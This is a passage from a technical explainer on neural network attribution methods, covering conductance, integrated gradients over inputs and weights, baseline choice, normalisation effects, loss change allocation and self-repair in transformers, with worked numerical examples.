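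Cond_j = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j) · (∂h_j/∂x_i) dα.

The product of derivatives is the part of the chain rule that passes through unit j, so the conductances of all units in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′). Suppose a hidden unit in min(1, a + b) computes h = a + b. At a = b = 1, its gradient times activation is zero, but its conductance is 1, which is the whole output.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found conductance slow to compute, and limited one experiment to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, simplified it. Moving the sum inside the integral turns Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) · ∂h_j/∂x_i into the rate at which h_j changes with α, which gives

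Cond_j = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h_j) · (dh_j/dα) dα.

Conductance is a path method on the hidden layer. A program can compute it by multiplying the gradient at each step by the change in activation since the previous step, then summing the products. *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) uses this version to find important neurons in models that rank search results.

The path through the hidden layer is usually curved, so conductance can differ from integrated gradients along a straight line in that layer. Suppose two hidden units compute h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and the output is h₁ · h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, conductance gives 1/3 to h₁ and 2/3 to h₂, while the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) in the hidden layer gives 1/2 to each. A straight line may pass through activations that no input can produce (here, any point where h₂ isn't the square of h₁). Conductance avoids such points, but its scores depend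 on earlier layers as well as later ones.

There is good evidence that conductance identifies important units, but mixed evidence that it beats simpler scores. Dhamdhere and colleagues tested it on an object-recognition network with 5,484 filters, which are groups of neurons that detect the same pattern in different places. Among the ten filters with the highest conductance for each image, ablating an average of 3.7 was enough to change the network's answer. However, the effect of ablating a single filter correlated more strongly with gradient times activation (0.92) than with conductance (0.79). Dhamdhere and colleagues say this test favours gradient times activation because removing one filter resembles taking a discrete gradient. They also trained small classifiers on the filters with the highest scores for a class of images. With five filters, accuracy was 69 per cent using conductance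 and 57 per cent using gradient times activation. With 20 filters, it was 88 and 84 per cent.

Shrikumar and colleagues reset 10 per cent of the neurons in a layer of a handwritten-digit classifier to their baseline activations at the same time. Conductance and gradient times difference predicted the change in output about equally well in both layers tested. DeepLIFT was more accurate, especially in the second layer, and ran in about 15 seconds, while conductance took more than nine minutes. Shrikumar and colleagues warn that gradient times difference won't always do this well, because it fails under saturation.

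Lundstrom and colleagues removed neurons from an image classifier in order of their average conductance. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-scoring neurons first quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy, but in the second-to-last layer the order made little difference. They also scored neurons by how much of the credit for one patch of an image passed through them. In a picture of two traffic lights, they removed the top 1 per cent of neurons for the patch around the right-hand light. The classifier's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996, and the credit moved to the left-hand light. The removed neurons were specific to the right-hand light, and the left-hand light was enough for the classification without them, much as b is enough without a in min(1, a + b).

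### Choosing a baseline

Everything so far used a baseline of zero. Other baselines give very different scores, even for min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1:

| Baseline (a, b) | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (−1, 0) | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Depending on the baseline, a is as important as b, half as important, twice as important or irrelevant. Completeness holds in every row, so we can't use it to tell which baseline is right. Each row explains the difference between the output and what it was at that row's baseline.

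*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline with an output near zero and no signal of its own. It uses a black picture for images, and for text it replaces each word's embedding, the vector that represents the word, with zeros. A row of zeros isn't a valid sentence, but the paper argues that training gives less important words shorter vectors, so a vector of zeros can stand for a word with no importance. It also warns that an output near zero isn't enough. Someone could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until its score for "elephant" is zero, but if that picture were the baseline, the attributions would partly reflect the microscope.

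With a black baseline, any pixel that is already black scores zero, because x_i − x′_i is zero. Lundstrom and colleagues give the example of a blackbird, whose pixels could get no credit for the answer "blackbird". A white baseline has the same problem with white pixels, and some researchers average the scores from both. Using a blurred copy of the image as the baseline makes the scores depend less on colour, but the copy differs from the original mainly at edges and fine detail, so smooth regions score low however the network uses them.

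Expected gradients avoid choosing a single baseline. Erion and colleagues proposed the method because black and white pictures are unlike anything in the training data. It draws baselines at random from that data and averages the scores:

EG_i(x) = E[ IG_i(x, X′) ], with X′ drawn from the data.

The scores add up to f(x) − E[f(X′)], the difference between this output and the average output over the baselines. If the baselines in the example are (0, 0) and (1, 0) with equal probability, a and b get 0.25 each. A black pixel now gets credit whenever the sampled image is lighter at that point. This takes more computation, but a program can draw a new baseline and a new position α at every step instead of computing a full integral for each baseline. The baselines are realistic, but the points between them and the input are still mixtures of two images.

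Using the average image as the baseline takes less compute, but it isn't equivalent, because a nonlinear network's output at the average input generally differs from its average output. The same applies to individual neurons. If a ReLU neuron receives −1 on half of the inputs and +1 on the other half, its average input is 0 and ReLU(0) = 0, but its average output is 0.5. So when each layer's baseline is its mean activation, one layer's baseline generally doesn't produce the next layer's baseline, and the scores are inconsistent across layers. Zero baselines can have the same problem, since biases may turn a layer of zeros into nonzero activations in the next layer.

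A zero baseline is easiest to justify for activations just after a ReLU. Lundstrom and colleagues prune neurons to zero there because a zero activation represents the absence of the neuron's feature.

A counterfactual baseline is an input chosen to contrast with the one under study, such as "The key to the cabinet" for "The keys to the cabinet". The scores then add up to the difference in B between the two prompts, and activations that are the same in both get a score of zero. This baseline is useful for studying how a model tells singular from plural, but it hides any component the model uses in the same way for both prompts, such as one that detects that a verb comes next.

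Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, construct the contrast automatically. They pick a reference image from another class and alter the input step by step so that the network's internal representation of it approaches that of the reference, then use the result as the baseline. A gradient search also produced the altered microscope, but that search aimed only for a low score, while Zhuo and Ge's aims at the representation of a real image. They report better attributions than earlier methods on images, handwritten digits and questions in text. However, because the method uses the model's own gradients to find the baseline, the contrast it explains can change from one model to another.

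Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee published the best-known comparison of baselines in 2020. According to Zhuo and Ge's summary, it covered black, white and blurred images, two kinds of random noise, training images, and the image farthest from the input in pixel values. Zhuo and Ge cite it for two problems, incomplete attributions from a black baseline and noise from sampled images. In 2024, they still found no consensus on which baseline is best. This is to be expected if the choice of baseline changes what the attributions measure, because a comparison can then rank baselines only for a given purpose.

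### Other paths and weightings

Even with a good baseline, maps of pixel scores often look speckled. A common explanation is that the output changes mostly along only part of the straight line from baseline to input. Along the rest, the gradients fluctuate with little net effect on the output, but the integral still adds them to the scores. Scores can also jump when the input barely changes. For max(a, b) with a zero baseline, a gets all the credit at (1, 0.99) and b gets all of it at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues prove that kinks from ReLU or max functions can cause such jumps, and that the jumps don't occur in a network whose gradients change smoothly.

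One response is to change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) builds the path in steps, each time first moving the features with the smallest partial derivatives at that point. Blur Integrated Gradients starts from a blurred image and gradually sharpens it, so that no separate baseline adds information. *IG²* follows its own search path, along which the output changes quickly.

Another response is to keep the straight path but weight the gradients along it. In *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification*, Kamalov, Al Falasi and Thabtah (2025) multiply the gradient at each position α by a function g(α). Completeness generally fails unless g is 1 everywhere. They tested the method on brain scans with g(α) = e^α, which emphasises gradients near the input, and judged that the highlighted regions matched clinical signs of dementia. They included no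 maps from ordinary integrated gradients for comparison, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the weighting helped.

Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026), in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*, interpret one family of weightings as the result of averaging scores over baselines drawn at random from the line between the original baseline and the input. A baseline at position s contributes only the part of the line from s to 1, so the gradient at α is weighted by the chance that s is below α. With uniform sampling that chance is α, and the scores add up to f(x) minus the average output along the line. In min(1, a + b), each input's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125.

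They prove that uniform sampling cuts the variance from random gradient noise to a third, and confirm this on three simple functions with artificial noise. But the scores also shrink. If the gradient is constant, the score halves while the standard deviation of the noise falls only to 58 per cent, so the noise is about 15 per cent larger relative to the score. The weighting helps when the gradient grows towards the input, but these tests don't show whether real networks behave that way.

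Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) made the broadest recent comparison of paths and weightings in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*. They tested six image classifiers with a black baseline and 200 steps, using three measures of how the model responds as pixels appear or disappear in order of their scores. Across the resulting 18 comparisons with ordinary integrated gradients, Guided Integrated Gradients did better in only two and Blur Integrated Gradients in nine. IDGI, which divides each step's change in output among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients, did better in 17. Myana and colleagues were promoting their own method, but they had no obvious reason to favour IDGI, its closest rival. On these tests, changing how each step's credit is divided helped far more than changing the path.

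Their own method also did better than ordinary integrated gradients in 17 comparisons, and performed about as well as IDGI. Their method divides each step's change in output among the pixels, with weights proportional to exp(g_i²/τ), where g_i is pixel i's gradient and τ controls how evenly the credit is spread. They report that it is about 47 times as stable as the next-best method when the input changes slightly.

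That stability comes partly from violating the dummy axiom. Since exp(0) = 1, a feature with no effect still gets some credit. If f = a and a second input b is irrelevant, then between (0, 0) and (1, 1), at their usual setting of τ = 3, a gets 0.58 and b gets 0.42. Credit spread this evenly hardly changes when the gradients do. The 18 comparisons don't reveal this error because they depend only on the order of the pixels, and a still ranks above b.

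## How are integrated gradients applied to weights?

The proof of completeness works for any set of numbers that the output depends on, so it also works for weights. We hold the input x fixed and move the parameters along a straight line from θ0 to θ*. The score of parameter i is

IG_i(x) = Δ_i · ∫₀¹ ∂B/∂θ_i (x, θ0 + αΔ) dα.

The average gradient now covers all the models between the baseline and the trained one. By the same proof as for inputs, the scores add up to the change in the behaviour measure:

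Σ_i IG_i(x) = B(x, θ*) − B(x, θ0).

In the two-weight network with a zero baseline, the weights at position α are w = 2α and v = 3α. At x = 1, the derivative with respect to w is the current value of v, which averages 1.5 along the path, so the attribution to w is 2 · 1.5 = 3. The derivative with respect to v is the current value of w, which averages 1, so the attribution to v is 3 · 1 = 3. The attributions sum to 6, as completeness requires. Gradient times weight gave 6 to each weight because it multiplied each by the other's full value instead of its average along the path.

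Software again replaces the integral with a sum over m points. One copy of the network can process all the points as a batch when the path runs through inputs, but when it runs through weights, each point is a different model, so the program has to change the weights m times. Each model can still process many inputs at once, so averaging the scores over a dataset takes about m times as long as computing an average gradient.

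### Layers without biases

For one family of networks, the integral has an exact solution. Suppose that a ReLU network has L layers of weights and no biases or normalisation, and that B is a logit or a difference between logits. If we multiply every weight by a positive number c, each layer multiplies the signal by another factor of c, and the ReLUs let positive factors through. Therefore

B(x, cθ) = c^L · B(x, θ).

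*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) uses the same property of the ReLU to prove that, without biases, multiplying the input by k multiplies the output by k. Multiplying all the weights by k multiplies the output by k^L, because the signal passes through L layers of weights.

Differentiating both sides with respect to θ_i shows that the gradient at cθ is c^(L−1) times the gradient at θ. On the path from zero, the weights at position α are αθ*, so

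IG_i(x) = θ*_i · ∂B/∂θ_i (x, θ*) · ∫₀¹ α^(L−1) dα = (1/L) · θ*_i · ∂B/∂θ_i (x, θ*).

Integrated gradients equal gradient times weight, divided by the number of layers. The two-weight network has two layers, so its gradient-times-weight scores of 6 and 6 become 3 and 3. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) uses the corresponding result for inputs to replace the integral with a single backward pass.

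Dividing every score by L doesn't change their order. So for a network of this kind and a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives the same ranking of weights as gradient times weight, regardless of the number of integration steps.

The totals for each layer are also uninformative. Gradient times weight adds up to the full output in every layer, so after the division each layer gets exactly 1/L of the output, whatever the input and the values of the weights, even if the weights are random. The scores can still distinguish between weights in the same layer.

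If B is a log-probability, the scores change by more than a factor of L. In the example with two tokens, gradient times weight gave each weight 0.015 because the probability of "are" was already close to 1. Integrated gradients from zero give each weight 0.345, and the total of 0.69 is the full rise in log-probability from a probability of 0.5. On a single input, w and v still rank equally, but averages over many inputs can rank weights differently from gradient times weight because the scores change more for confident predictions.

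With biases, the two methods can rank parameters differently even on a single input. Adding a bias of 4 to the output of the two-weight network makes it compute v · ReLU(w · x) + b, which is 10 at x = 1. Gradient times weight gives 6 to w, 6 to v and 4 to b, so the bias ranks last. Integrated gradients give 3, 3 and 4, so the bias ranks first. This happens because integrated gradients split the 6 that w and v produce together, while b produces its 4 alone. In deeper networks, a bias can also switch a ReLU on or off partway along the path, and then one score is no longer a fixed fraction of the other.

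Residual connections, which are standard in transformers (the networks behind current language models), have a similar effect. They add a layer's input to its output, so part of the signal skips the layer. Some of the signal therefore reaches the model's output through a few weights and some through many, and integrated gradients divide each part among a different number of weights.

### Normalisation and the path to zero

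A normalisation layer rescales activations to a standard size. Batch normalisation uses the average and spread of each activation over a batch of inputs, while RMSNorm, common in language models, divides a layer's activations by their root mean square. In both cases, the overall size of the weights just before the normalisation layer doesn't affect its output. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) calls a group of weights scale-invariant if multiplying the whole group by any positive number leaves the function unchanged, and gives the example of a convolutional filter whose output goes into batch normalisation.

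A small example shows what this does to a zero baseline. Let two neurons receive the input x = 1 through weights w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, and let a normalisation layer divide both activations by the length of the vector they form. Take the first normalised activation as the behaviour measure:

B = w₁ / √(w₁² + w₂²) = 3/5 = 0.6.

If both weights shrink by half, B is 1.5/2.5, which is still 0.6. B stays at 0.6 along the straight path until the weights reach zero, where the formula divides zero by zero. There is therefore no gradual change in B to split between the weights.

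The individual gradients don't vanish, though. As *Norm matters* (2018) shows, the gradient of a scale-invariant group is inversely proportional to the length of its weight vector. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (2017) makes the same point about training, where shrinking the weights leaves the output unchanged but enlarges the updates. At position α, the gradient is 1/α times as large as at the trained weights. Gradient times weight is 0.384 for w₁ and −0.384 for w₂, so their integrated gradients are

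±0.384 · ∫₀¹ (1/α) dα,

which are infinite. A program that uses a finite number of steps will report finite scores, but they depend on that number. With 10 steps, w₁ gets 1.12, with 100 steps it gets 1.99, and with 1,000 steps it gets 2.87, while w₂ gets the same scores with a minus sign. The sum is always zero. This follows from a fact noted in *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effect of Batch Normalization on Gradient Descent* (2018), that scale-invariant weights are at right angles to their gradient.

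Real normalisation layers add a small constant ε to avoid dividing by zero, and *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) notes that scale invariance holds only while ε is small enough to ignore. If we add ε = 0.00001 under the square root in the example, the integral becomes finite and completeness holds. But B is still 0.599 when the weights have shrunk to 1 per cent of their trained values, so it does nearly all of its falling to zero in the last hundredth of the path. The scores then depend heavily on ε, which has nothing to do with what the network learned.

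Moving later weights at the same time makes the scores finite but not much more useful. Suppose a weight v = 10 multiplies the normalised activation, giving an output of 6. Along the path from zero, w₁ gets a score of 3.84, w₂ gets −3.84 and v gets 6. The layer before the normalisation gets a total score of zero, although deleting w₁ alone would reduce the output to zero.

The severity of this problem depends on the network. Batch normalisation normally uses stored averages after training, and if the program keeps these fixed, the output shrinks with the weights. RMSNorm always uses the current activations. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) describes transformers as only approximately scale-invariant, because biases, residual connections and the last unnormalised layer break exact invariance. The output is then not completely constant along the path to zero, but much of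 its change can still occur in a short stretch near the path's start. A baseline with nonzero weights avoids the problem as long as the path doesn't pass close to zero.

### Where should the path start?

The two-weight network gives quite different answers from different starting points:

| Baseline (w, v) | Score of w | Score of v | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 3 | 5 |
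| (−1, 1) | 4.67 | 1.33 | 6 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The zero baseline suits the question of how the trained weights together produce the whole output. It requires no second model and, unlike other fixed baselines, stays the same if someone rescales w and v in opposite directions. However, it has the problems with normalisation, and training never produced the shrunken networks along the path.

The weights from before training are a natural baseline for measuring what training changed, but they are random, and the result can depend on their values. The rows for (1, 1) and (−1, 1) could be two random starting points for the same trained network. In the second row, w is negative for the first third of the path, so the ReLU blocks the signal and v gets no credit for changing during that time.

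Another drawback is that a weight gets no credit if training leaves it unchanged. In the last row, w is already 2 at the baseline and scores zero, yet deleting it would remove the whole output. This can happen to entire layers. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, froze the first layer of an image classifier at its random initial values and found that the classifier trained about as well. With the initial weights as the baseline, every weight in that layer would score zero, even though the image reaches the rest of the network through it.

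For a fine-tuned model, the obvious baseline is the model before fine-tuning. Both ends of the path are then working networks with the same internal arrangement. The scores cover only what fine-tuning added, so this baseline is useful for studying, for example, how a chat model learned to refuse requests, but not how it makes verbs agree with their subjects if the base model could already do that. Arora and colleagues apply expected gradients along such a path, but the weights this method selected did more damage to other abilities than those selected by a learned mask.

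An independently trained model is a much worse baseline, even if it has the same architecture and lacks only the behaviour under study, because hidden neurons have no fixed order. If we swap two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the network computes the same function. Training from a different random start can therefore put a similar feature in any position in the layer.

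Consider a network that computes ReLU(w₁ · x) + ReLU(w₂ · x). With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1, its output is the absolute value of x. A second network with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1 has the same output, but the neurons have swapped places. Halfway along the straight line between these two networks, both weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. At x = 1, integrated gradients from the second network to the first give +1 to w₁ and −1 to w₂. The scores cancel, as they should, but each is as large as the whole output even though the two networks compute the same function.

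The remedy is to reorder the baseline's neurons so that each one lines up with its closest counterpart in the trained network, and to match their scales. In this example, reordering makes the two networks identical, so all the scores are zero. In practice, the two networks may have learned different features. Some neurons will then have no good counterpart, and their scores will still partly reflect an arbitrary matching.

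### Filters that remove blur and noise

Super-resolution networks turn a small image into a larger, sharper one. In blind super-resolution, the network also has to repair damage such as blur or noise without being told which kind is present. *Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) used integrated gradients over weights to test whether a single network has separate filters for each kind of damage. A filter here is one small square grid of weights in a convolutional layer.

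The baseline model had to lack the ability in question, its output had to show the same picture as its input, and its weights had to be close to those of the target model. The baseline was therefore a network trained to enlarge images that had only been shrunk, and the target was the same network after 100,000 steps of fine-tuning on images that could also be blurred or noisy. The behaviour measure was the squared error between the output and the original image, and the path between the two models' weights had 100 steps. One of the two architectures tested was SRResNet without its batch normalisation layers, so scale invariance wasn't a concern for that one.

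A filter that matters for every image will also score highly on blurry ones. To find filters specific to blur, Xie and colleagues subtracted each filter's average absolute score on noisy images from its average absolute score on blurry ones. They did the reverse for noise. When they left out this subtraction, removing the top deblurring filters also damaged denoising. The scores after subtraction no longer add up to the change in error, and because they are based on absolute values, a filter whose change made the restoration worse can rank as high as one whose change improved it.

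They ran two tests on the top 1 per cent of filters. One test put the baseline's filters back in those positions and measured how much the output changed. The other started from the baseline and retrained only the filters in those positions. They measured the retrained network by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is in decibels and is higher when the output is closer to the original image. The table gives the averages over three random seeds:

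| How the filters were chosen | Output change, blurry (×10⁻³) | Output change, noisy (×10⁻³) | PSNR after retraining, blurry | PSNR after retraining, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients over weights | 6.68 | 6.62 | 28.05 | 25.79 |
| Filter gradients along an input path | 4.31 | 4.22 | 26.47 | 25.47 |
| Size of the weight change | 0.18 | 0.49 | 26.76 | 25.45 |
| Random | 0.07 | 0.04 | 27.03 | 25.53 |

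The first test strongly supports the method. Restoring the top deblurring filters left blurry images blurry but hardly affected denoising. How far a filter moved during fine-tuning was a very poor guide to its effect, so most of the largest changes were apparently not responsible for deblurring or denoising. Gradients along an input path were a much better guide, but not as good as gradients along a path through the weights.

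The retraining test gives more mixed support. Retraining all the filters gives 29.20 decibels on blurry images and 26.71 on noisy ones. Retraining the chosen deblurring filters recovers about 1 decibel more than retraining random ones, but for the denoising filters the gain is only 0.27. Filters chosen by the other two methods do worse than random ones, which Xie and colleagues could not fully explain. One possible reason is that a filter's importance in a finished network doesn't show how easily the rest of an unfinished network can adapt when that filter changes.

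The filters for deblurring were mostly in the later layers, while those for denoising were spread more evenly. Xie and colleagues could tell whether a new image was noisy or blurred by comparing its top filters with the two lists, with 98 per cent accuracy for noise and 96 per cent for blur. The experiments covered only one strength of blur and one of noise.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Without Forgetting*, use a similar method to teach a network new kinds of restoration one after another without losing the old ones. Their baseline is a network fine-tuned to reproduce its input. For each new task, they briefly train the whole network, compute integrated gradients over 50 steps, and select the highest-scoring layers and then the highest-scoring filters within them. They add some dissimilar filters with high scores, restore all the other weights, and continue training only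 the selected filters.

Feng and colleagues then reset filters to the baseline and compared the result with resetting the same number at random. On hazy images, the intact network scored 27.52 decibels, and the hazy images themselves scored 15.55:

| Share of filters reset | Selected filters | Random filters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 23.15 | 26.95 |
| 1% | 16.10 | 18.79 |
| All selected filters, or as many at random | 15.48 | 18.74 |

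Resetting all the selected filters, between 2 and 3 per cent of the total, completely removed the network's ability to clear haze. The output was almost identical to the hazy input rather than garbled. But random resets were also very damaging. At 1 per cent, they reduced image quality by 8.7 decibels, compared with 11.4 for the selected filters. On snowy images, the two kinds of reset had nearly the same effect at 1.5 per cent.

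The comparison with random filters may also be too easy. The method trains only the selected filters on each new task, so if the tested networks were trained this way, everything they learned about haze was in those filters. Resetting them would then remove the ability even if the filters had been poorly chosen. A better control would be to train an equally large random selection of filters in the same way and measure the network's performance. The closest evidence comes from tests on synthetic images, where average performance fell by 0.25 decibels without the choice of layers and by 0.39 decibels without the choice of filters, which suggests a real but modest benefit.

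The same filter can be selected for more than one task. When Feng and colleagues extended the sequence to ten tasks, 54 per cent of the filters selected for the fourth task had already been selected for an earlier one. Their method omits the subtraction that Xie and colleagues used, so it can select filters that matter for restoration in general.

### Following the path of training

A straight line from the initial weights to the trained ones ignores the route that training took. Lan and colleagues follow the actual route in a method called Loss Change Allocation. If θ_t is the set of parameters after t training steps and L is the loss on the whole training set, the score of parameter i for one step is

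A_(t,i) = (θ_(t+1,i) − θ_(t,i)) · (average of ∂L/∂θ_i between θ_t and θ_(t+1)).

This method applies integrated gradients to weights, using the weights at the previous training step as the baseline. The scores for one step add up to the change in loss at that step, and the scores for all steps add up to the change over all of training. A negative score means the parameter's movement helped lower the loss. The same formula works with any differentiable measure of behaviour in place of the loss L.

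The route affects how the credit is divided but not the total. Suppose training moves the two-weight network from (1, 1) to (2, 3), which raises the output from 1 to 6. On a straight line, w gets 2 and v gets 3. If w moves first, w gets 1 and v gets 4, and if v moves first, w gets 3 and v gets 2. Two training runs that end with identical weights can therefore have different scores.

This is useful in a history of training, but it makes the scores less suitable for describing the finished model. Weights also reverse direction during training, about once every seven steps in one of the networks that Lan and colleagues studied. Such a path violates the condition, in the axioms of Lundstrom and colleagues, that no feature reverses direction. A weight can even end where it started and still have a large score, whereas its score along the straight line would be zero.

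The integral matters even for a single training step. Ordinary gradient descent moves each parameter by −η times its gradient, where η is the step size. If we assume the gradient stays constant during the step, the parameter's score is −η times the squared gradient, which is never positive, so every parameter would seem to help at every step. In reality, a parameter's movement can hurt, because steps can overshoot, momentum can keep parameters moving after the slope has changed, and small training batches give gradients that differ from those of the full training set.

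Lan and colleagues compared averaging the gradient over each training step with using only the gradient at its start. They estimated each average from the gradients at the two ends of the step and its midpoint, giving the midpoint four times as much weight as each end, and added more points where the error was too large. For a 20-layer ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, the resulting scores summed to within 0.04 per cent of the total change in loss. Using only the starting gradient overestimated the fall in loss by about 1,190 per cent, because the small errors at each step nearly all had the same sign and so accumulated instead of cancelling.

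With the accurate scores, an average of 50.7 per cent of the ResNet's parameters helped at each step, and the average was between 50 and 58 per cent across all the networks and optimisers tested. Most individual parameters helped at about half of the steps and hurt at the others. The loss still fell because the helpful changes were slightly larger or more common than the harmful ones. A weight's score at any single step is therefore a poor guide to its role in training.

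Adding up the scores by layer gave a more stable result. In ten runs of the ResNet, the first and last layers raised the loss over the whole of training, while every other layer lowered it. Lan and colleagues tested this by freezing each of these layers at its initial values. Freezing the last layer lowered the final loss, but freezing the first layer didn't, because other layers then reduced the loss less. The scores accurately describe what happened during training, but they don't reliably predict what would have happened if a layer hadn't changed.

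Further experiments suggested that the last layer hurt because it lagged behind the others. Momentum makes each update depend partly on old gradients, which at the usual setting are nine steps old on average. As Lan and colleagues reduced this delay for the last layer alone, that layer went from hurting to helping, but the neighbouring layers began to hurt. The method is much slower than training because it requires gradients over the entire training set at every step, and Lan and colleagues applied it only to small image classifiers.

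### Averaging around the trained weights

In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez criticise conductance and neuron integrated gradients for never varying the parameters. Both methods change only the input and score a neuron's activations. The criticism is correct for weights. In the two-weight network, moving x from 0 to 1 gives the hidden neuron a conductance of 6, but that doesn't determine how to divide the 6 between w and v. Xie and colleagues object to the input-path method in their comparison on similar grounds, and their removal test gives the objection some experimental support.

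Payne and colleagues instead vary the input and the parameters together. The product space is the set of all pairs of an input and a parameter setting. They choose a set of inputs S_x and a set of parameter values S_θ, then average the gradient over both:

score_i = E[ ∂B/∂θ_i (x, θ) ], with x drawn from S_x and θ drawn from S_θ.

In the experiments, S_x is the training set and S_θ is a ball around the trained values, whose radius the user chooses. The same samples also give three other measures, including the variance of the gradient.

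The main score is called integrated gradients, but it has no baseline and doesn't multiply the average gradient by a change in the parameter, so the scores don't have to add up to any particular total. In the two-weight network, averaging over any ball around (2, 3) small enough to keep the ReLU active gives 3 for w and 2 for v, the same as the plain gradient. The method measures sensitivity over a neighbourhood, so it can show whether a gradient is typical of nearby models, but it doesn't divide the output among the parameters. It also depends on the scale of the weights, since the same radius is a proportionally larger change for a small weight than for a large one.

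To test the scores, Payne and colleagues set parameters to zero in order of score and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from deleting parameters at random. They used an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a 34-layer one trained on ImageNet. The average gradient and its variance identified important parameters at all three neighbourhood radii they tried. Another measure, stability, identified important parameters at a large radius but unimportant ones at a small radius.

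Deleting the parameters that scored highest on images of only one class reduced the F1 score for that class, a measure of classification accuracy, to zero, while the F1 score over the whole dataset remained at about 0.60. These results show that the scores contain information about importance, but random deletion is a weak baseline. The pruning tests don't compare the scores with the plain gradient or with gradient times weight, so they can't show whether averaging over the parameter space improves on one backward pass at the trained weights.

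## When do gradient attributions mislead?

Gradients can miss a saturated effect, positive and negative values can cancel in an average, and rescaling the weights changes raw slopes. Changing the formula fixes each of these problems. The problems below are harder because some would affect any method that gives each weight a single number, and others concern what we can conclude from a correct number.

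### Weights that matter only together

In the two-weight network, the output is w · v = 6 at w = 2 and v = 3, and integrated gradients with a zero baseline give each weight a score of 3. They would give the same scores if the output were 1.5w + v, which is also 6 at these values. But deleting w removes 6 from the product and only 3 from the sum, and we can't tell from the scores alone which function the network computes.

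The missing information is the interaction, the part of the output that appears only when both weights are present:

interaction = B(both) − B(w only) − B(v only) + B(neither).

This is 6 for the product and 0 for the sum. For min(1, a + b) at a = b = 1 it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either input alone already produces the whole output. Three common ways of measuring a part's importance handle the interaction differently:

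| Output | Interaction | Effect of deleting one part | Effect of restoring one part alone | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5w + v | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| w · v | 6 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| min(1, a + b) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The effect of deleting one part includes the whole interaction between the parts, while the effect of restoring one part alone includes none of it. In these examples, integrated gradients assign half of the interaction to each part. Deleting a part therefore has a larger effect than its integrated gradients score when the parts depend on each other, and a smaller effect when they can replace each other.

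No deletion experiment can show that half is the right fraction, because other splits fit the results equally well. One good option is to report interactions alongside the scores, but there are many of them, one for every pair of weights. Second derivatives can estimate interactions with less computation. In the two-weight network, the estimate is w · v · ∂²B/∂w∂v = 2 · 3 · 1 = 6, which is exact. In a larger network, differentiating the gradient once more gives each weight's combined interaction with a chosen group of weights, without listing the pairs. This still misses interactions among three or more weights, which are common in deep networks because the signal passes through a weight in every layer. Another option is to delete or keep a group of weights as a whole, without dividing the credit within it.

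### Parts that compensate for each other

In min(1, a + b), the remaining input was already large enough to keep the output at 1 after the other was deleted. In a language model, later parts can also change their contributions after an earlier part is deleted, an effect researchers call self-repair.

Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, which a final normalisation and matrix multiplication turn into logits. A component's direct effect on a logit is the contribution from its term in the sum. Ablating the component removes this direct effect and also changes what later layers compute from the component's output.

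McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating a layer of a 7-billion-parameter model had a smaller effect than the layer's direct effect for most layers and prompts, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information. They gave the model prompts about facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts. The ablation and direct effects correlated poorly except in the late layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. Some MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. Dropout, which randomly switches parts off during training, can't explain this compensation because the model was trained without it.

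In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text in models from several families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. For some heads, the direct effect hardly predicted the ablation effect, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

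Part of this repair doesn't require any later layer to react. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by a scale S that depends on its length. If an ablation changes the scale to S′, and DE is the head's direct effect, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in DE.

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and removing it makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the head's effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication because the ratios are very noisy.

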